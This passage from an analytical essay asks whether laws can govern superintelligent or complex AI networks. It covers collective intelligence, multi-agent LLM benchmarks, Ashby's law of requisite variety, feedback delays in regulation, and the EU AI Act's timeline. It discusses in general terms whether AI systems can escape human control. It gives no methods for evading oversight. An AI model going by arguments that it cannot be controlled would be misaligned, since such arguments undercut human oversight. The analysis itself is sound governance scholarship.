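Bostrom's MegaEarth example holds even if large populations are quite inefficient. If discoveries grew only with the square root of the population, a million times as many people would still make a thousand times as many discoveries. The example fails only if extra people add almost nothing, which Goetz believed but didn't show.

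### Corporations, states and markets

Some writers set the threshold much lower. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they have abilities that individuals lack. One of his examples is *kaizen*, the Japanese factory system introduced after the Second World War. Managers couldn't teach every worker everything about making a car, so they had to guess which facts about the whole process would be most useful. Those facts helped workers improve their own step.

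Hillis makes a similar case but adds that these systems are superhuman only in some ways and much weaker than people in others. A corporation can follow every bill through Congress and lobby over details that no citizen could track. The price system could be another example, since prices reflect more facts about tin than any manufacturer knows.

All these systems can do things that individuals can't, but so can two people carrying a piano. In the discussion with Hillis, Alison Gopnik suggested that a band of foragers may already be a superintelligence compared with one of its members. If she is right, people have always lived inside superintelligences, and the word means little more than "collective intelligence". Calling today's networks superintelligences in this sense gives no reason to think that law can't govern them, since legal systems developed among such collectives and are partly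 made of them.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to beginners, accepts that corporations are strong examples of collective intelligence but calls them superintelligent only in a limited sense. A corporation can design every part of a phone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can do these jobs in parallel. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second a move. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates this slowness with a shoplifter who takes chewing gum from a store owned by the American retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but no faster than anyone else would. The collective planning went into the company's rules and training months or years earlier.

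AISafety.info also doubts that ten thousand average physicists working together could have invented general relativity. Dividing the work doesn't help if the problem depends on one hard idea that none of them can grasp. This is plausible, though nobody can test it, and Einstein didn't work entirely alone. He needed a kind of geometry that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn it. A collective supplied much of what Einstein used, but he still had to work out how to use it.

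### The limits of dividing the work

In 1967 the American computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why extra processors speed up a computer less than one might hope. The same reasoning applies to people. Some part of most tasks has to happen in sequence, since nobody can test an aircraft before somebody has built it. Call that share *s*, and suppose that *n* workers can divide the rest perfectly. If one worker needs one unit of time for the whole task, *n* workers need *s* for the sequential part and (1 − *s*)/*n* for the rest. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

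speed-up = 1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*]

When *s* is 5 per cent, ten workers finish 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 workers 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 workers 19.6 times as fast. No number of workers can finish more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time. Végh (2020) argues in *Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* that the law, properly interpreted, applies to every kind of parallel processing.

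Real groups do worse than this because people spend time keeping each other informed. Suppose each worker adds 0.01 per cent of the original time in meetings and messages. A hundred workers then finish about 14 times as fast as one, but a thousand finish only 6.6 times as fast. Beyond about a hundred workers, each additional worker delays the job.

However, Amdahl's law assumes a task of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. If a thousand workers all work at once for 95 per cent of the time, and wait for one of them to do a sequential step for the other 5 per cent, they do about 950 times as much as one worker would in the same time. A coffee chain can therefore serve millions of customers a day, although it can't make a single cup much faster than a small café can.

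Neither formula covers a step that nobody in the group is able to do.

### A chess game and some theorems

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely seen as the best chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and their side, the World Team, played whichever move got the most votes. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of voters in 1996. To avoid a repeat, Microsoft, which hosted the game, added an online forum, a slow timetable and four young experts who recommended moves.

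One of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, became the centre of the team. For the tenth move, she recommended one that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it won 53 per cent of the vote. She kept a branching record of possible continuations and added the suggestions and refutations that people posted on the forum. Much stronger players, including a Russian grandmaster, began sending her their ideas because she would include them. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

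Software later proved that the World Team could still have drawn after the 50th move. On the 54th, voters chose a losing move that Krush had recommended, although the other three experts had recommended moves that would have held the draw. Four moves later, an email mix-up delayed her advice in reaching the website, and voters chose a weaker move by 49 per cent to 44, but the game was already lost. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

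The World Team played far better than most of its members could have alone, yet it lost to one man. Voting can't explain how well it played, because separate votes on each move can join the beginning of one plan to the end of another, much as the three judges' votes added up to a contradiction. The team needed somebody to put the analysis together, and it then depended heavily on her judgment and her email.

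Mathematics is a different kind of test, because a vote can't make a proof correct. In January 2009 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed on his blog that many people try to solve a hard problem together in public. The goal of the first Polymath project was to find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem says that on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, anyone who marks a fixed share of the squares, however small, must complete a line somewhere. Two mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with tools from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary argument.

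It took the group about six weeks to find one. Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen reported in *Massively collaborative mathematics* (2009) that 27 people had written some 800 substantive comments over 37 days. This was remarkably fast, but the group was small even though anyone could join.

A later project shows more clearly what such a group does well, which is improving a proof that already exists. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie less than 70 million apart. A Polymath project led by Terence Tao studied his proof, found many steps that could be tightened, and within months cut the figure to 4,680. Then James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, found a different method that gave 600, and Tao independently arrived at much the same idea. The project combined the new method with its own work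 and got down to 246. The group was better than any individual at refining the proof, but the two big new ideas came from people working on their own.

### Societies of people and agents

These collectives consisted almost entirely of people. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next great rise in intelligence to come from societies of people and AI agents. They think the familiar picture of a single machine improving itself until it surpasses everyone is almost certainly wrong.

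They argue partly from history. The intelligence of primates grew with the size of their groups, they say, and language then let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so in that respect the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. Language models learn from this written record. The authors think the next step is a world where eight billion people deal with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. An agent could split a hard problem among copies of itself and merge their results, and the copies could do the same.

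Evans and colleagues draw their experimental evidence from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote steps that resembled a discussion between several people who questioned and corrected one another. The researchers report that this "society of thought" accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems, a claim they tested by deliberately prompting and amplifying the conversation. The models developed this behavior when training rewarded only correct answers.

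This is good evidence that considering several points of view helps a model reason. But the whole debate happens inside one model, so it doesn't show that several separate models would do better. If anything, it suggests that a single system can get some of the benefits of a society on its own. If a single model counts as a society, almost any future advance in AI would confirm the prediction that intelligence will grow socially.

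The history also leaves out the members' own ability. Chimpanzees live in groups, but no group of them, however large, would develop writing. Evans and colleagues could answer that human brains evolved for life in groups, but each brain still had to become good enough to learn a language. A great rise in intelligence might come from more capable members, as well as from more members or better links between them.

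### One better mind

Bostrom's other two forms suggest how a single system might outperform a society. In the example where 5 per cent of the work is sequential, one worker who is 25 times as fast finishes sooner than any number of ordinary workers, because she speeds up the sequential part too and doesn't have to keep colleagues informed. *Superintelligence 5* adds that a group's diversity isn't a decisive advantage, since one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

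*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes a related argument from information theory. Processing a message can't add to the information it carries about its source. An agent that sees only another agent's summary of a document therefore can't learn more from it than the document contains, and it usually learns less. In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts, as long as both did the same amount of reasoning. The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given. Dividing the work can help when a model uses long material poorly or when the team has more computation.

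Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this on a wider range of tasks. They compared one agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately, in some a coordinator directed them, in some they all talked to each other, and in some a coordinator directed agents who could also talk among themselves. The researchers matched the computing budgets. On four of the six sets of tasks, the average scores were as follows:

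| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

A financial question often needs company filings, news and other sources, which several agents can search at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check materials that everyone could already see and a third do the crafting, and it used much of its budget on messages. The worst kind of team, whose members didn't communicate, scored 70 per cent lower than the single agent in Minecraft. On software repairs, every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent.

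Teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If this pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, though people will also give the models harder ones. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The pattern is also loose, because the formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

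Adding agents also costs money. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. They counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which users usually pay for. Agents used the fewest tokens on average in teams of about eight, but the total rose with every increase in team size. These figures don't show which team built the best software.

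None of these experiments includes a quality superintelligence or a society of billions. Most used teams of similar models without people, so they lacked the different kinds of error that made physicians and models more accurate together. Still, they are evidence that connecting more agents is not enough to produce a higher intelligence. How much a team improves performance depends on the task and on who coordinates it, and on some tasks working as a team makes performance much worse.

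The choice between a society and a single better mind may also be less stark than either side suggests. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, and companies with thousands of employees are already building the most capable models. A company can't copy its best engineer, but if it built a model better than that engineer, it could run a million copies of the model. The result would be both a better mind and a very large collective.

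## Whether a complex network can be controlled at all

A network might escape control because it can do more different things than anyone has responses for, even if it isn't a superintelligence and has no goals. Hillis and Dyson both make this argument. They rely on the law of requisite variety, a theorem by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby about how far a governor can narrow the range of outcomes. The theorem is correct, but it has a condition that their argument leaves out.

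### Twelve disturbances and three responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) describes regulation as a game. One player picks a disturbance, the other player, the governor, sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome for each pair. The governor wants few outcomes, ideally only one. Variety is the number of possible disturbances, responses or outcomes.

Suppose that rain raises a reservoir overnight by a whole number of centimetres from 1 to 12. In the morning a keeper reads the level and sets a gate to let out 0, 1 or 2 centimetres. If she lets out nothing after a rise of 1, 1 after a rise of 2, and 2 after a rise of 3, the water ends up 1 centimetre above its old level each time. She can bring rises of 4, 5 and 6 to 4 centimetres in the same way, and so on. The twelve possible rises then leave four possible levels, which are 1, 4, 7 and 10 centimetres above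 the old one.

She can't get below four levels, however she uses the gate. Under any one setting, two different rises leave two different levels. At most three rises can therefore lead to the same level, one for each setting, so twelve rises produce at least four levels. In general, if there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, and no response gives two disturbances the same outcome, at least *r*/*c* outcomes remain.

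Ashby also states this in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Twelve disturbances amount to 3.58 bits and three responses to 1.58 bits. The difference is 2 bits, or four outcomes.

No experiment could refute this, since it concerns only how entries can fit into a table. Ashby compares it to the fact that four objects can be arranged in a square but three can't. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences.

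But the minimum of *r*/*c* holds only if no response gives two disturbances the same outcome. Ashby calculated that if a response can give up to *k* disturbances the same outcome, the minimum falls to *r*/(*ck*). With *k* = 4, three responses may be enough to bring all twelve disturbances to a single outcome. A tortoise's shell is an extreme case, because it never changes yet leaves the animal equally unhurt by a great many different bites and blows.

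The theorem also concerns only the number of possible outcomes, not how far apart they are. Suppose the keeper gets a larger gate whose three settings let out 0, 4 or 8 centimetres. She can now bring every rise down to between 1 and 4 centimetres. There are still four possible levels, but they are much closer together than before. If her job is only to stop the water rising more than 4 centimetres, three settings are enough to handle all twelve disturbances.

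### Whether a governor needs a model

A keeper who controls a water level has to know how far the water has risen. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) makes a much stronger claim, that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system has to build a model of it. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to regulate the internet, because nobody has a model of everything that happens there.

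Their proof supports much less than the title suggests. They call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Suppose that in some state of the system the regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by using one action more often and the other less, so it isn't the best possible regulator. If the two actions lead to the same outcome, a simpler regulator could do equally well by always using one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed action for each state of the system.

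"Model" means only this in the theorem, so a guard who closes a level crossing when a train approaches and opens it afterwards has a model of the railway. A regulator that always does the same thing also has a model, if nothing else would work better. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they consider these unnecessarily complex. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, as Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*.

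Predictable outcomes may also be bad. One commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagined streets that tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that fights the rubbish succeeds only some of the time, so its results vary and have higher entropy than those of a regulator that does nothing and gets dirty streets every time. Another commenter fairly replied that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy meant good results. But people who cite the title of Conant and Ashby's paper to argue about how to run a society usually have good results in mind.

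In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that the 1970 proof doesn't establish the claim in its paper's title, and prove a different result. They call a machine a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its surroundings stay within acceptable limits for ever. An observer can always interpret such a machine as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them when its sensors change. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the machine. The same is true of any beliefs an observer attributes to Watt's governor.

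Neither theorem shows that a government needs a detailed model of the internet. A health inspector can close restaurant kitchens that have rats without a theory of the restaurant trade, as long as she has a reliable way of finding the rats.

A regulator does need information. A reader of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* applied the theorem to European AI law and concluded that regulators who can't see how AI is developing can't keep its effects predictable. That may well be true, but the 1970 theorem can't support it, because the theorem assumes perfect information. Ashby's earlier work is more relevant. A regulator can't respond differently to two situations that look the same to it, so poor information leaves it with fewer usable responses than its formal powers allow.

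### The argument from variety

Hillis takes Ashby's law to mean that a controller must have as many states as the thing it controls. He concludes that individuals can't control corporations or nation states. Dyson takes it to mean that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Applied to the internet, the argument runs:

1. To control a system, a governor needs at least as much variety as the system has.
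2. A global network has more variety than any person or government.
3. So no person or government can control it.

The network has enormous variety. Even 300 phones, each either on or off, have more combined states than the observable universe has atoms.

A governor doesn't need as many responses as the system has states. A thermostat with two states, on and off, can keep a bedroom warm even though the air in the room can take far more states than anyone could list. Ashby's law compares the governor's responses with the disturbances it has to deal with, which may be a tiny part of everything the system can do. Ashby warned that size itself doesn't make large systems hard to regulate. The difficulty usually comes from the variety of the disturbances, which tends to grow with size but doesn't have to.

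One of Ashby's exercises shows how small that variety can be. A ship's bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds, and the helmsman can put the rudder in one of fifty positions every second. Together these controls carry about 6.3 bits a second. The wind, waves and traffic vary far more than that. Since the controls are normally enough to keep a ship safe, Ashby asks the reader to infer that the disturbances threatening its safety seldom exceed about 6 bits a second. The remaining variation either makes no difference to the ship or calls for a response that the crew would make anyway.

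So the argument needs a weaker premise, that a governor must have a different response for each disturbance that requires a different one. It then has to show that a global network produces more such disturbances than any government can answer, which depends on what the government wants to achieve. If it wants to stop accounts from sending more than 100 messages an hour, it has to distinguish only two situations for each account. It delivers the next message if the account is under the limit and blocks it if the account has reached the limit.

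Suppose instead that the goal is for nobody to read anything false. The governor can still only deliver or block each message, but choosing correctly now requires knowledge of every subject people write about. A governor may have as many responses as Ashby's law requires and still miss the goal because it picks the wrong one.

A few rules can be enough to govern a system that faces a huge number of possible sequences of events, if the same kinds of event keep recurring. Ashby imagines a heated water bath to which one of three things can happen at any moment: a draught cools it, sunshine warms it, or someone puts a cold object in it. Over 400 such events there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits, and full regulation requires at least as many sequences of responses. A device with three rules, one for each kind of event, can produce all of those response sequences. General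 laws work in much the same way. A legislature doesn't have to foresee each theft, because it can define theft once and leave the courts to apply the definition.

### Rules and delegation

A government can also reduce the variety it faces. If each of twenty drivers on a road may keep to the left or the right, there are over a million combinations. A rule to keep left leaves only one for the drivers who obey it, so the police have to deal only with those who don't. Ashby uses "constraint" for anything that makes the real variety smaller than it first appears. He thought that when a governor can neither gain capacity nor lower its standards, its only hope is to discover a constraint. A legislature can also create one, but some of the variety this removes may have been useful. For example, a law that forced all websites to work alike would make the web easier to govern but much less valuable.

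A controller can also cope by delegating. Ashby separates the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, which deals with the disturbances. If the regulator works perfectly and obeys, the controller has complete control over the outcome without handling any disturbances. For example, a council that caps the traffic through a village makes one decision, and the computers of the firm that runs the traffic map supply the variety of responses needed to meet the cap.

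In his best-known political remark, Ashby asked how far a dictator can control a country, and answered that Hitler's control over Germany, as far as his own power of regulation went, amounted to "just 1 man-power". He added that the future would have to test this statement. Hillis's claim about corporations rests on the same reasoning. That reasoning may well be right about what one person can do unaided, but Hitler had ministries, a police force and millions of people who did as he ordered. A judge who orders a company to delete some records likewise relies on the company's own staff to find them.

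Delegation works less well when the delegates have aims of their own or tell their superiors what they want to hear. The controller then has to check on them, which also takes variety, though usually far less than doing the work. For example, the council can check on the firm with just a camera that counts cars, while the firm has to find a route for every driver.

Hillis also says that large organisations often manage to treat outside influence as noise, which should worry governments more than his use of the theorem does. A company that pursues revenue is itself a governor, and a new tax is one of the disturbances it tries to cancel. It may move its headquarters, redesign the product or split a large transaction into several small ones, and each move may call for a different response from the state. The company adapts to the state's rules, so the state faces more disturbances the more inventive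 the company is.

Ashby mentioned the case in which several regulators compete within the same system, but left it to game theory. His theorem doesn't determine which one wins. A state can counter many moves with one well-chosen rule. For instance, if it taxes sales in the country where the customer lives, a company can no longer avoid the tax by moving its headquarters abroad.

Hillis doesn't think people are powerless either. In the same discussion he called the question a matter of the balance of power. He proposed designing something like the laws of robotics into corporations, which he thought should be easier than designing them into imaginary machines. That proposal would be pointless if Ashby's law ruled out control.

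### Variety at the right scale

A government may have enough responses in total but have them at the wrong scale. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, extend Ashby's law to systems with many parts. They show that such a system needs enough variety at every scale, both in what its parts do separately and in what they do together. They count two situations in the environment as one if both require the same response.

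They give the example of two thermostats in two rooms. If the rooms get cold at different times, thermostats that always switch on together can't keep both rooms comfortable, though each works well on its own. Policy can fail in the same way. If towns have different educational needs, a single national school policy won't fit them all. Conversely, a town acting alone couldn't effectively set trade policy or regulate a corporation that operates across the country.

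The same group of people can't have unlimited variety in both its individual and its coordinated actions. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate this with a hierarchy of seven people. If each person makes three yes-or-no decisions independently, the group makes 21 separate decisions and can produce over two million patterns, but nothing makes its members act together. If everyone copies the leader, only three separate decisions and eight patterns remain, but each decision moves seven people. Summed over all scales, both arrangements have 21 bits, since 21 × 1 = 3 × 7. A group therefore has to give up some detailed responses to get more coordinated ones, and vice versa.

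Small disturbances often need no response. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of raindrops on a surface, which a large structure can ignore, though it must respond to bigger changes or perish. The paper criticises Ashby's law for overlooking this difference. The criticism is a little unfair, because the term *k* in Ashby's extended formula allows for many disturbances that have the same outcome.

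The multi-scale version shows more clearly which goals are out of reach. No central office can decide what is best for each of 6 billion internet users, though it can leave those decisions to local officials or software. Governments acting separately can't enforce a worldwide limit if the activity moves to whichever country allows it. The hardest goals to meet are those that require both uniformity and detail, such as a single worldwide rule on offensive speech that suits every language and national history.

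Goals that call for the same response almost everywhere are more promising, provided that somebody can act on a large enough scale. The ozone treaty had such a goal, since it limited the same few groups of chemicals everywhere and didn't require anyone to manage individual refrigerators. However, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam caution that comparing amounts of variety can prove that a governor must fail, but not that one will succeed.

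### Dyson's third law

Dyson lists Ashby's law as the first of three laws of artificial intelligence. He takes the second from the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that the simplest complete description of a complex system's behaviour is the system itself. This would rescue the argument from variety only if the model that Conant and Ashby's title requires had to be complete, because then nothing smaller than the network could govern it. But a governor doesn't need a complete model. The keeper's gauge is more useful because it treats all the ways in which rain can raise the reservoir by 5 centimetres as one case.

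The third law is Dyson's own. He claims that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Unlike Ashby's law, it has no defined terms or proof, so it is better read as a conjecture.

Whether Dyson's law holds depends largely on what counts as understanding. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, knew exactly how it searched for moves, but they couldn't have predicted its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov without it. Dyson could reply that playing chess isn't real intelligence, but if he said the same of every system that people come to understand, his law would be true by definition. The law fits brains and today's large AI models fairly well, because nobody can yet explain in detail how either produces most of its behavior.

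People might still be able to control an intelligent system even if Dyson's third law is true. Brewers managed fermentation for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive, and people ride horses without understanding their brains. Dyson points out that people can build a working system without understanding it. He calls this a loophole in his law and considers it dangerous, because nobody could then prove that an AI system is good, and our relationship with it would rest on faith.

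Poor understanding of a system makes control less reliable, especially in new conditions, but not impossible. Airlines can't prove that a pilot will land safely, so they test her, put a second pilot beside her and record what both of them do. But tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to try. Brewers often lost batches for reasons they couldn't explain until Louis Pasteur traced the spoilage to other microbes. Tests of a single language model can also miss a bias that appears only when copies interact, like the drift towards the letter M.

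### Corrections that come too late

A governor can have the right response and still fail because it acts too late. Ashby's game assumes that the response takes effect before the outcome begins, as when a mouse sees a cat and reaches its hole before the cat strikes. The thermostat in a heated water bath can't detect that someone is about to put a cold flask in the water, so it acts only once the water has begun to cool.

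Conant and Ashby call the thermostat's method error-controlled regulation. It can never be perfect, because it can correct an error only after the error has occurred. A cow in a cold wind does better than a thermostat, because its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled.

If corrections come quickly, waiting for an error costs little. Let *x* be the distance between some quantity and its target. At each step, a governor subtracts 80 per cent of the deviation that it measured *d* steps earlier:

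*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − 0.8 · *x*(*t* − *d*)

Suppose that *x* has been at 10 up to the start. The table compares three cases: this governor with no delay, the same governor with a delay of two steps, and a governor with that delay that subtracts only 20 per cent.

| Step | 80%, no delay | 80%, delay of 2 | 20%, delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | 6 |
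| 4 | 0.0 | −15.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 21.5 | −0.3 |
| 13 | 0.0 | −32.0 | −0.2 |

With the delay, the stronger governor cuts the deviation from 10 to 2 in one step. But it is still using old measurements of 10, so it subtracts 8 twice more and drives the deviation to −14. By the time it measures the overshoot, the error is larger than the one it started with, and each swing is bigger than the last. Doing nothing would have left the deviation at 10. The weaker governor is slower at first, but it never overshoots by more than 0.4.

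With a delay of two steps, the swings die away only if the governor subtracts less than about 62 per cent of the measured error. With a delay of ten steps, the limit is about 15 per cent. A governor with a longer delay must therefore make smaller corrections, which is a drawback when the problem is urgent. Watt's governor can also surge if it corrects too strongly for its delay.

The model fits law best where an authority keeps adjusting something using old figures. Officials who base fishing quotas on surveys several years old may cut the quotas when the fish have already recovered, and raise them when the stock is falling again. Central banks have a similar problem, since a change in interest rates can take a year or more to affect prices. But central bankers know the delay exists and try to allow for changes they have already made, whereas the governor in the model keeps no record of its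 corrections.

Most legislation works differently. A speed limit is in force before anyone drives too fast, so it acts more like the mouse than the water bath, and it doesn't become stricter each time the average speed goes up. A rule that a company must show a medicine is safe before selling it works the same way. When a legislature responds late to a harm, usually either the harm continues in the meantime or the new law fits a product people have stopped using. Growing swings are less likely, because legislatures seldom keep correcting the same thing at every step.

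The size of a delay still depends on the speed of the system, since *d* counts the system's own steps. A year is short for a forest, but a trading program can place thousands of orders in a second, so a person who waits to see what it does cannot correct it in time. Stock exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically after a sharp fall. Similarly, the years it takes to pass a law matter more when the activity it is meant to govern changes quickly.

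## Whether law is too slow

Many people think that technology now changes faster than any legislature can respond. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, a term that appears in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). In one of its chapters, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the American legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technology was speeding up while legislation, regulation and court cases were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, he argued, authorities oversee some activities with outdated rules and leave others without proper oversight.

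People who call the law slow may mean any of four delays. One is the time before anybody in authority notices a harm or takes it seriously. A faster parliament would not have helped the residents of Grenfell Tower in London, who complained about fire safety for years before a fire killed 72 people there in 2017. Judge and Elahi's *Regulation fit-for-complexity* cites the fire as one of many disasters in which people knew of the danger and nobody acted.

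Somebody then has to write a rule, which usually takes several years if it needs a statute. Enforcing it takes inspectors, evidence and often a lawsuit, and somebody has to replace it once it is out of date. When Lord Robens reviewed British workplace safety law in 1972, he thought its most basic defect was that there was too much of it. Parliament responded two years later with a general duty on employers to keep their workers safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". That duty covers warehouse robots, which few people had in mind in 1974, so a broadly worded rule may not need replacing for a long time.

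Making rules faster can also be a mistake, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, cities and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A town could easily have kept cars out of its centre in 1900, but nobody knew then how many cars there would be. By 1960 people knew, but they had built their houses and shops assuming they could drive.

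Judge and Elahi see the same dilemma with large AI models. A flaw in one model passes into every product that other firms build on it, so the flaw may have spread almost everywhere before the harm is visible. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, because some will be wrong. For lawmakers, being able to correct a rule may therefore matter more than making it early.

### The EU's AI Act

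The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI by statute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission publishes its draft |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2024 | The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt the Act |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to amend the Act |
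| July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems begin (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems inside products begin (originally August 2027) |

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A program that ranks job applicants counted as high-risk and was subject to strict rules, while a spam filter was subject to almost none. This doesn't work for a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which has no single purpose and may help with a diagnosis, write a poem or repair a computer program. Lawmakers therefore added a chapter on the duties of model providers. Every provider has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models also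 have to deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over the model.

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, argues in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) that this episode proves nobody can write a law for AI in advance. He points out that lawmakers could fix the Act in time only because it was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared. He is right that broader wording would not have been enough, since the flaw lay in sorting systems by purpose at all. But member states had partly foreseen the problem and were already discussing provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. The slow negotiations also gave lawmakers time to see a mistake that a faster legislature would have passed into law.

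The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Lawmakers had planned this delay. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A firm with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

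Lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which they had not planned to do, because the technical standards were late. The Act states these duties in general terms, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and relies on the standards to turn them into tests that an engineer can run. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the proposed amendment to 19 November 2025 and its entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. Under the new dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will face the Act's main duties more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

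But the amendment took only eight months, and besides the postponement, it banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced such images around the turn of the year. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. Almost everyone agreed that the images were harmful, and lawmakers could describe the conduct in a few lines.

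### How far AI moved in the meantime

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023 while the Parliament was still debating the draft. It put it at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, the month in which the duties on general-purpose models began. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which is small compared with the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In May 2026 METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

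Between GPT-4 and the first legal duties on such models, the length of task that models could complete half the time grew about sixtyfold. This doesn't prove that the law fell sixty times further behind, because METR measures what models can do on a particular set of tasks, not how many people use them or how much harm they cause. A duty to assess a model's dangers also applies equally well to a model that can do four-minute tasks and one that can do two-day tasks.

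A change in technology, like one of Ashby's disturbances, calls for a new rule only if the old one no longer works. The arrival of general-purpose models was such a change, but most improvements in METR's measure are not, though they may make enforcement more urgent. The numbers in a law go out of date fastest. The Act identifies the most advanced models mainly by how much computation was used to train them, and as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it.

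### Laws that can change

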